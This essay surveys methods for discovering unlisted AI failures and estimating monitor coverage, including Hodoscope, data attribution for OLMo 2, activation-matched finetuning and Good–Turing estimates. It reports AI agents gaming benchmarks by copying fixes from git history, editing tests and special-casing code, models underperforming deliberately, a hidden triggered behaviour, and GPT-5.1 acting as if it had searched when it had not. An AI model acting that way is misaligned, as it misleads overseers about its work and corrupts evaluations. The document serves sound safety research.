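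A description has an advantage over a list of features because it can combine common ideas into a rare one, such as "the agent is about to tell the employer about the overdue balance", without needing a dictionary entry for every combination. It could also express how the ideas are related, which GAVEL's rules can't do.

The main danger is that a language model may invent the description, since it can write a fluent, plausible sentence from very little information. If the activations represent a debt and an employer, the model may add that the agent wants to put pressure on the debtor, because that is how such stories usually go. Questions can also suggest their own answers. Asking what the agent is hiding, for example, implies that it is hiding something.

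One way to check a description of a model's activations is to treat it as the middle of an autoencoder. A second network sees only the text and tries to rebuild the original activations, and a description that has little to do with them will give a poor reconstruction. This tests the text as a whole much better than it tests each claim. Suppose the activations are (3, 4, 0.3), representing a debt, an employer and an intention to conceal the letter. A description that omits the concealment might lead to (3, 4, 0). The squared error is then only 0.09 out of a total of 25.09, so the reconstruction is 99.6% accurate even though it lacks the part that matters most. Inventing the same intention when it is absent would also add an error of only 0.09. Shi and colleagues report similar mismatches in real models, where a small part of the activations can have a large effect on behaviour.

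Changing the activations gives a stronger test. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened the internal-conflict feature, the model admitted that it remembered the word, which is better evidence than a suggestive feature name. Likewise, if part of an agent's activations represents an intention to conceal a letter, removing or strengthening that part should predictably change what the agent does. Researchers can also give the describing model random activations, or activations from unrelated text, to see how often it reports concealment anyway. This control is needed because annotators have found themes even in random directions.

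Outsiders can't easily run such tests on the largest models. Shi and colleagues note that several of the field's results, including explanations graded by other models, come from companies' self-published reports on models that only those companies can access. Other researchers can examine the methods but can't easily repeat the measurements.

False descriptions also matter more when the thing described is rare. Suppose the agent writes 100,000 letters, ten of which reveal a debt to an employer. If the descriptions correctly mention eight of the ten, and falsely mention a disclosure in 0.1% of the others, they will flag about 108 letters, only eight of them correctly. The firm could find the eight by reading all 108. It would have a much harder time checking 108 reports of a hidden intention, because the letters might look innocent whether or not the intention was there.

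The example also assumes that somebody searched the descriptions for disclosures. Nobody will read 100,000 of them, so the firm would probably use an LLM judge. If the judge's prompt contained the firm's original list, it could pass over an accurate description.

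## Can comparing behaviour reveal failures nobody named?

An LLM judge can read a record of misconduct without flagging it. In *Hodoscope*, Carnegie Mellon researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action by an AI agent assigned to fix a bug in a program. The agent had run git log, a command that lists past changes to a program's code. Because of a mistake in the test's setup, the list included the official fix, so the agent could copy it. Claude called the command "a routine investigation step". When the researchers told Claude that some agents used git log to look up answers, it immediately flagged the same action.

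This is one example with one judge, and programmers routinely run git log for good reasons. A developer could fix the judge's prompt with one sentence, but only after someone discovered the trick.

Hodoscope is a tool for finding failures that nobody has named. It compares groups of agents and shows a person what one group does much more often than the others, without classifying any action as bad. The researchers reason that models rarely all misbehave in the same way, so a shortcut that one model has found should stand out. Hodoscope needs only a record of what the agents did, whereas searching for unnamed features with SAEs requires the models' activations.

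### How the comparison works

Hodoscope first splits each run into single actions, such as a command or a file edit. A language model then summarises the action and its likely purpose, in about ten words each, leaving out file and project names. One example from the researchers is "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic", which could describe work on any program. Without this step, actions would tend to group by project rather than by behaviour.

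An embedding model turns each summary into a row of 3,072 numbers. A method called t-SNE reduces each row to a point on a flat map, placing similar summaries close together. Hodoscope then estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, by putting a small smooth bump on every point and averaging the bumps. Finally, it compares the densities:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ f_h(p)

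Here f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, K is the number of groups, and the sum covers every group h other than g. The formula subtracts the average density of the other groups from the density of group g. If three agents have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at some point, the difference for the first agent is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. The map shows areas with a positive difference in red, and a reviewer clicks on points there to read the original actions.

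Hodoscope can also suggest an order for reading the actions. It starts with the most distinctive one, then scores each remaining action by multiplying a weight based on the density difference by the distance to the nearest action already chosen. If one git log command has been chosen, a second one right next to it on the map scores almost zero, so the next suggestion comes from another part of the map.

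### A shortcut in Commit0

In the Commit0 benchmark, most of the code is removed from a real program and an agent has to rewrite it. When the researchers compared 15 models on it, one red area for MiniMax-M2.5 consisted of commands for reading a project's history. The original code was still in that history, and the agent had been copying it, a flaw nobody had reported before.

*Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes a simple fix in which agents now get a copy of each program without its history. Five models scored lower when retested.

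| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

MiniMax-M2.5 also took nearly four times as long, as one would expect of an agent that now had to write the code. The evidence about the other four is weaker. Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and each of the others lost two, which could partly be ordinary variation between runs.

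The researchers also used Hodoscope to rediscover two known problems. The first was cheating on ImpossibleBench, which gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. Comparing GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the ordinary versions revealed several ways of cheating, including editing the tests and adding code for special cases. The second was the git log trick on SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark from the opening example. Each of the three investigations took the researchers less than ten minutes of reading and no more than 12 actions.

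They then measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating.

| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Standard outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

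Hodoscope clearly beats reading at random, but the second row weakens the case for its central idea, comparing groups. On two of the three benchmarks, the tool did almost as well without the comparison, because git commands were common enough in the cheating model's own runs to form a dense cluster. The comparison helped much only on ImpossibleBench, where the result without it also varied widely.

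The ranks also slightly overstate how easy the cheating would be to find. The researchers began counting only after they had chosen the right group to examine, and they decided when the search had succeeded by using a fixed rule based on what the cheating was already known to look like. A person who saw a single git log command at rank 1 might overlook it, as Claude did. Still, reading the first four actions from each of the 15 models on Commit0 would mean reading only 60 actions. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, and using older, weaker models for the summaries and embeddings worked about as well.

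### When the comparison finds nothing

If all the groups misbehave equally often, the formula gives zero. With three densities of 0.30, for example, it gives 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. If every version of the debt-collection agent writes to employers equally often, comparing the versions would not reveal the problem, although comparing the agent with human staff might. The firm can find a failure without naming it in advance, but only if it picks a comparison group that doesn't share that failure.

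A very rare failure is also hard to find, because one or two actions don't form a visible cluster.

The summaries could also hide the difference between a letter to a debtor and a letter to his employer. Both might become "Sent a letter about an overdue balance / For obtaining payment", which would put them at the same point on the map. Leaving out names helps Hodoscope group similar work on different programs, but here the problem is who receives the letter. The firm could change the instructions so that summaries mention recipients, but only if it already suspected that recipients mattered. Splitting runs into single actions would probably also hide a plan whose steps each look ordinary, like some of the plans OpenAI found in its long-running model.

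When a cluster stands out, somebody still has to recognise it as a problem. Many differences are harmless, such as a different way of debugging. A reviewer may also sense that something is odd without being able to name it, like the testers who found GPT-4o "slightly off".

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A developer can also compare a model before and after a stage of training, then look for the training examples that caused a change. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* does this for OLMo 2, an open model from AllenAI, and the training stage is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each DPO example has a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the accepted ones and less likely to give answers like the rejected ones.

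The researchers took prompts from real users and had both versions of the model answer them. They ran both answers through the earlier version, averaged the activations over each answer, and calculated

behaviour change = average for the new answer − average for the old answer

They did the same for the training examples:

training direction = average for the accepted answer − average for the rejected answer

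Cosine similarity then measures how closely a behaviour change matches a training direction. The researchers computed it for every pair of prompt and training example and clustered the results. Each cluster groups prompts whose answers changed in a similar way with the examples that may have caused the change.

In one cluster, the model used more bold text, and in another it gave longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the earlier version refused and the later one obeyed. Some of these requests included a harmless instruction about format, such as "no more than 50 words". The matching training examples were faulty because the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it. On 120 requests with such instructions, the later version gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time. Without the instructions, it almost always refused.

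The researchers tested whether the training examples were responsible. They averaged the behaviour changes from 150 such requests into one probe, used it to rank all 378,341 examples, altered the data, and repeated the training.

| Change to the training data | Harmful answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | |
| Remove 30,000 random examples | 6.67% | 13% |
| Remove the 30,000 ranked highest | 2.86% | 63% |
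| Swap the answers in 30,000 random examples | 4.96% | 35% |
| Swap the answers in the 30,000 ranked highest | 1.66% | 78% |

Swapping answers at random also reduced the behaviour by about a third, so the probe's choice of examples doesn't account for the whole 78%. Swapping the highest-ranked examples also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to 68.2%, while removing them caused no such drop. Twenty language models had written the answers in the data. A variant of the ranking identified the four worst models, and removing every example that involved them cut harmful answers by 85% but discarded at least 92,000 examples.

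Clustering contributed less to the discovery than these figures might suggest. The cluster mixed requests that used the formatting trick with ordinary harmful ones, so the researchers don't claim in their web article, also titled *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, that clustering alone would find the trick again. Compliance with harmful requests was also already a listed concept, but standard tests lacked examples of the new kind of prompt that caused it. Clustering might miss a rare behaviour entirely. The researchers' main example used 350 prompts, and a behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 1,000 has only a 30% chance of appearing in a sample that size.

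Evidence on whether removing examples helps is mixed. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that simple methods based on probes did about as well as a much slower standard technique. But *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested several methods, including variants of the one used on OLMo 2, on broad behaviours learned from example answers. Removing the examples these methods selected often worked less well than removing random ones. A developer who discovers a broad change in behaviour may therefore be unable to remove it by filtering the data, and may have to monitor for it.

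#### Making a model to compare with

Outsiders often have no access to the earlier version or the training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) create a substitute by training a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. The substitute learns the suspect model's everyday behaviour but gets no examples of behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances.

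One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out from ordinary ones by about six standard deviations, so an auditor could get a hint of the behaviour without guessing its exact trigger. The method also picked out models that cheated on coding tasks or deliberately did badly on tests. It did much worse on possible political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where none of the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts was relevant. The researchers had also written some test prompts to be close to the triggers.

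This comparison fails in much the same way as Hodoscope's. If the unwanted behaviour is common on ordinary prompts, the substitute learns it too, and the difference disappears.

### Letting a judge look for unnamed problems

OpenAI has tried giving more of the work to LLM judges. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes judges that look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then consider whether the model did something to cause it. Nobody tells the judges which failures to expect. In one case, ChatGPT didn't ask what an ambiguous request meant, so the spreadsheet macro it wrote deleted all of a user's data. In another, it ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help.

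Conversations with worsening moods were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models, so they are a better place to look for failures. Most may still be harmless, though. If 2% of other conversations broke a rule, about 4% of these would. Looking for worsening moods will also tend to miss failures that users enjoy or never find out about.

*Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* reports that judges often accepted an agent's sophisticated excuse for cheating. The researchers therefore leave the final decision to a person. Sheahan found that more capable judges detected problems more accurately, so the case for human review may weaken as judges improve. The two approaches can also work together, with judges sorting the clusters and people checking the unfamiliar ones.

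### From a discovery to a monitored concept

After finding a suspicious cluster, a developer has to confirm that it is a problem, define it, collect examples and test a monitor. Hodoscope supplies some of the examples, because the cluster contains real cases. For ImpossibleBench, the researchers picked six actions from the clusters and added them to a judge's prompt, with short explanations of why they were cheating. This took less than ten minutes. The original prompt already told the judge to look for cheating and said that editing tests was never acceptable.

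| Judge | AUROC before | AUROC after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC by 6.5 points, but it still caught nothing at a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4.1 improved in both AUROC and recall at that rate. The strongest judge got much worse, perhaps because it focused on the tricks in the examples at the expense of others, even though the prompt described the examples as non-exhaustive. A developer should therefore test the new prompt on other kinds of cheating before replacing the old one, or run both.

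Some failures, once discovered, can be fixed without a monitor. Removing the history from Commit0 stopped agents from copying it, which is more reliable than trying to catch them. Neubig writes that tools like Hodoscope will become part of the benchmark's regular checks, so they may find the next shortcut before it distorts the scores.

None of these studies measures the time from a first sign of trouble to a working monitor. The short reading times start only after somebody has decided to investigate, and that decision can take much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a habit that began with GPT-5.1, when its models started mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. No falling test score or unusual training measurement pointed to it. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, OpenAI had measured a 175% rise in the word "goblin" after GPT-5.1's launch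 but apparently wasn't very concerned. It found the cause only months later, after the habit had worsened in GPT-5.4 and users had complained.

A comparison between groups then led OpenAI to the source. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the other modes. Training for this personality had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread from there. OpenAI switched off the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward.

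The debt-collection firm could do something similar. If summaries that include the recipient revealed a cluster of letters to employers, the firm could block such letters and use the ones it found to start a training set for a probe that also detects less obvious disclosures. If it has kept the agent's old letters, it can run the new monitor on them to find debtors whose employers already know about the debt.

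## Can anyone measure how much a list misses?

Nobody can measure a list's coverage directly, because some failures go unnoticed. Researchers instead compare the list with something they can count, such as a model's predictions, the features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a log of past failures. Each comparison shows only what the list misses relative to that reference.

### Completeness for one task

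Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a classifier's accuracy remains when its predictions rely on a list of concepts. They replace the activations at one layer with a score for each concept, which measures how closely the activations match that concept's direction. A small network approximates the original activations from these scores, and the rest of the classifier uses the result to make its prediction as usual.

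completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (full accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

If a classifier is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions from the concept scores alone are right 80% of the time, completeness is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 0.75.

One missing concept can reduce the completeness score to zero. Suppose a classifier sorts the debt-collection firm's letters into correct and incorrect. A letter to the debtor should mention the debt, and a letter to anyone else should not. If all four combinations of recipient and content are equally common, knowing only whether a letter mentions the debt is no better than guessing, so completeness is 0. Adding the concept "addressed to the debtor" raises it to 1. Yeh and colleagues generalize this example to a larger set of concepts, where leaving out any one has the same effect.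 They also divide the score among the concepts using Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain, which would give each concept half in this example.

The completeness score applies only to one prediction task and one set of examples. If the classifier judged only whether letters were polite, a list of concepts about tone could score 1 without including anything about debts or employers. To calculate completeness for safety in general, the firm would need examples labelled for every kind of harm, but it can't label a harm it hasn't thought of.

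Rare harms also barely affect the completeness score. Suppose a concept matters in one letter in 10,000, and a classifier with 95% accuracy gets all of those letters right. Without the concept, it gets them all wrong, but its overall accuracy only falls to 94.99%. If random guessing is 50% accurate, the completeness score is still 0.9998.

### Coverage of a model's own features

A developer can compare tests against SAE features, which don't depend on one task. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) ran ten public benchmarks through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded how active each feature of an SAE was.

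coverage of a feature = its total activation in a benchmark / the average total for all features

A score of 1 is average for that benchmark. The researchers averaged each feature's scores over the ten benchmarks and called the feature missing if the average was below e^(−5), or about 0.007. By this standard, 314 features, about 1%, were missing. Their names included "The assistant needs to explain its limitations or capabilities" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". One of the lowest-scoring features was for keeping professional boundaries when asked to role-play. The best-covered features included one for English Premier League football.

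The 1% figure offers limited reassurance, because a feature counts as present even if its activation is only a hundredth of the average. Nine of the ten benchmarks individually lacked at least 30% of the features. Many of these gaps are harmless, since a mathematics test doesn't need questions about football. A language model judged 5% to 35% of the features to be relevant, depending on the benchmark.

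An active feature also doesn't mean that anyone has tested the behaviour. A question about the history of fraud may activate a fraud feature without testing whether the model will help commit fraud. A benchmark may also test a behaviour without the matching feature being counted. The researchers calculated coverage from the benchmarks' inputs, which may be why some features about what an assistant does in its replies are missing.

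Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a fifth of the examples each time, and the scores hardly changed. Using an SAE from a different model led to similar themes but not the same individual features. The researchers point out, however, that a concept absent from the SAE can't appear as a gap.

The firm could use the same calculation to compare its agent's real letters with its test letters. Features that are common in the real letters but missing from the tests would suggest what to test next. One of them might be a feature for employers, though someone would still have to read the list and ask why the agent was writing about employers.

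#### Coverage of harmful prompts

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores sets of safety tests more directly. The method, earlier called RACA, records a model's activations on a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts and finds the 64 directions along which the activations vary most. The simplest of its six scores is the share of these directions that at least one test prompt activates strongly. Another is the share of pairs of directions that are active together, which is included because attacks often combine concepts in unusual ways.

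Adding useful tests raises the scores, while padding changes them little. On one benchmark, adding successful jailbreaks to a test set raised the average of the six scores by 18%, while adding harmless prompts raised it by 3%. Older measures, which track the activity of individual neurons, rose by 13% with the jailbreaks and by 43% with the harmless prompts. Increasing the number of harm categories from two to ten, while keeping the number of tests fixed, raised the six-score average by 52%.

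A test set's score depends on which harms the method was calibrated on. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated the method on two categories of harm. Test sets about two other categories scored 25% lower than equally large sets about the original two. They take this as evidence that their method measures the concepts it was calibrated on, and it is good evidence of that. But the effect is unhelpful for someone looking for blind spots. If the firm calibrated the method on threats and deception, replacing some of its threat tests with tests for disclosing debts could lower the test set's score. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring tests might throw out the ones that covered an unlisted harm.

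### Leaving out a category on purpose

A leave-one-out test measures how well monitors catch a harm they weren't built for. The developer removes one category of harm, retrains the monitors without it, and counts how many cases of that harm still raise an alarm. Suppose the firm does this for each of its three concepts, with these invented results:

| Concept removed | Share of its cases the other monitors still flag |
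|---|---|
| Threats | 50% |
| Deception | 30% |
| Requests for payment details | 10% |
| Average | 30% |

This average estimates u, the share of unlisted failures that set off a monitor for something else. The test can't measure coverage because it shows what happens to failures outside the list, not how many there are.

OpenAI ran a test like this by removing categories from its judge's prompt. The judge still flagged most of the serious cases but often rated them too low for people to review, so a developer has to decide before the test what counts as catching a case. An average over categories can also mislead, as it would for the lie detector that caught nearly every lie of one unfamiliar kind and none of another.

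A developer can easily remove a category incompletely. Many threats are also deceptive, so deleting the examples labelled "deception" leaves some deception in the data labelled "threats". The developer has to remove every example that contains the harm, whatever its label, and do the same with the data used to set thresholds.

The result applies only to the harms on the original list, all of which somebody was able to name. Harms that nobody named may have less in common with the listed ones, and if so, the true u is lower than the test's estimate. The firm could make the test harder by removing groups of related harms together, such as everything to do with money.

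### Freezing the list before a release

Another test is to fix the list before a model's release, then look for problems that aren't on it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took people's conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, which the researchers added to their list before freezing it. After the release, they audited real conversations to see whether the list had missed an important kind.

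The frozen list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. The researchers had predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT conversations, and the audit after the release found none. If a behaviour occurs at that rate, a random sample of 100,000 conversations has about a 95% chance of containing at least one case. But a misbehaviour just below the threshold could still occur almost 300 times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations.

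The result also depends on whether the audit would detect a new misbehaviour. The evidence that it would is one earlier case, which the researchers call "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. When the researchers later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it found the behaviour, so the audit could have revealed it before release. Williams and colleagues describe this as limited evidence because calculator hacking was relatively common.

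The simulation can also differ from real use. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. An unlisted failure that depends on those differences might not appear in the simulation. Their ChatGPT data also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software, so the finding of nothing new doesn't extend to those.

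Simulations are likely to miss very rare failures. In the researchers' example, a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, so a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

### Estimating the chance of a new type

It is possible to estimate how common unseen failures are without finding any of them. Suppose the firm has logged 500 failures and sorted them into types, and 10 of the types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

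10 / 500 = 2%

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea from Alan Turing. Its classic use is to estimate the chance that the next animal an observer sees belongs to a species not yet recorded.

To see why it works, imagine writing each of the 500 failures on a card, shuffling the cards and turning over all but one. The last card shows a new type only if no other card has that type. This is true of ten cards, and each card is equally likely to be last, so the chance is 10 in 500. Strictly, this is the chance that the 500th failure is a new type after 499 others, but the chance for the 501st is almost the same.

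*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, gives the exact relationship. If a type accounts for a share p of all failures, the chance that it is absent from the first n is (1 − p)^n. The chance that it is absent from those and then comes next is p(1 − p)^n. Adding up all the types gives

expected chance of a new type = Σ p(1 − p)^n

In n + 1 failures, a type with probability p occurs exactly once with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)^n. The expected number of types seen once, divided by n + 1, is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all types, which is also the probability that the next failure after n is of a new type. So the number of types seen only once indicates how much remains unseen.

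If the firm has a monitor for every type in its log, it can estimate its coverage at 98%. This is the closest any of these methods comes to measuring coverage itself. The remaining 2% is a share of failures, not letters, so if one letter in 100 contains a failure, about one in 5,000 contains a failure of a new type.

Related formulas estimate how many new types a larger sample would contain. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses one to estimate how much knowledge a language model has beyond what has already appeared in its outputs.

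#### How long to keep testing

A developer who recalculates the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it is low enough may be stopping during a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with £1 and bets that fewer than 10% of test sessions will contain a new type of failure. The gambler's money is multiplied by 1.05 after each session without one and by 0.55 after each session with one. If the true chance is exactly 10%, the bet is fair, since

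0.90 × 1.05 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 1

If the chance of a new type is above 10%, the gambler loses money on average. So as long as the chance is at least 10%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. Once the money reaches £20, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%. Getting there takes 62 sessions in a row with nothing new, and each new type sets the gambler back about 12 sessions. The full method averages over bets of different sizes and starting times, so that the many new types found early on don't ruin the gambler.

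Li and colleagues tried the method on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. A language model described the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 types. At the start, about 15% of sessions would have contained a new type. On average, it took 3,045 randomly drawn sessions to establish that this figure had fallen below 10%. Almost one session in ten could still contain a failure of a type nobody had seen, which is weak assurance for so much testing.

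The method assumes reliable labels. In one variant, a fast but imperfect judge labels every session and the developer carefully checks only some of them. This reduced careful checks from 3,045 to 896, but the developer had to run 8,943 sessions.

#### What counts as a type

Progress is slow partly because the failures are divided into so many types. At most 1,033 of the coding sessions contained a failure, so each type had fewer than two failures on average. The debt-collection firm's estimate would be zero if it put all 500 failures into one type called "harm", and 100% if it treated every failure as unique.

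Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect with data from wearable sensors. They found 14 types when they sorted movements only by activity, and 78 when they also used the sensor's tilt and the movement's intensity. As the types became finer, a larger share of the data fell into types with few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data belonged to types seen fewer than five times.

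Pal and colleagues calculated that 95% from the observed frequencies, which give a type that never appeared a probability of zero, so it isn't an estimate of unseen types. The figure is still relevant to monitoring, because a type with four examples is on the list but may have too few to train and test a probe.

Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as a new type if the existing fixes wouldn't have prevented it. If the firm has blocked letters to employers, another such letter in the log is not a new type, but a voicemail that a relative can hear is. This definition ties the estimate to what the firm would have to do next, although someone has to judge whether each fix would have worked.

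#### When the log is misleading

The Good–Turing estimate is relative to the failures that people or monitors can detect. Suppose that for every 100 failures in the log there are another 25, such as letters to employers, that never get into it. The next failure then has a 20% chance of being one of those, and a 2% chance of being new if it isn't. The true chance of a failure absent from the log is

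0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 21.6%

but the estimate remains 2%. If the firm logs only failures that set off its monitors, the log will tend to confirm its list. It could instead have people read a random sample of letters, including those that raised no alarm. The coding-agent study has a similar weakness. It counted every session that an earlier judge had scored 70 or more as free of failures, so it would miss an agent that did what the user asked but caused harm along the way.

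The estimate also assumes that future failures will have the same mix of types as past ones, but users can change that mix. If a scammer discovers that a polite refund offer gets past the monitors, he will repeat it and may tell others, so a type of failure that was very rare last month can become common. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between testing and real use, but only if the developer knows how the two differ.

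A new model can change which types of failure occur and how often. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, so even a perfect log from earlier models would have shown no sign of it. The firm would need to start a new log after a major update, or at least check whether the old failure types still occur at similar rates.

Even an accurate estimate gives every failure equal weight. The unseen 2% might all be spelling mistakes, or it might include a letter that gets someone fired. Li and colleagues add that sampling can't put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

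### Known and unknown hazards on the road

Carmakers face a similar problem. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with vehicles that cause danger even though nothing is broken, for example when a camera fails to recognise an unusual obstacle. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The same division works for the debt-collection agent:

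| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | An ordinary payment reminder | A harmless kind of letter that nobody has considered |
| Unsafe | A threat to a debtor | A letter to an employer, before anyone notices the problem |

The standard requires developers to test how the vehicle behaves in known hazardous scenarios, then improve the design or restrict its use. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance with long drives on public roads and randomised simulations, and handle any they find in the same way. They must show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but they don't have to prove that they have listed every scenario. Once the vehicle is on the road, they must keep watching for hazards.

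The firm could likewise set a limit of, say, one unlisted failure per 100,000 letters. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen letters and find no unlisted failures. At a minute per letter, that is 5,000 hours of work, and the result would apply only to the version of the agent that wrote those letters. The reviewers would also need to recognise an unlisted failure. If they thought it was normal to write to a debtor's employer, they could read every letter and still report no failures.
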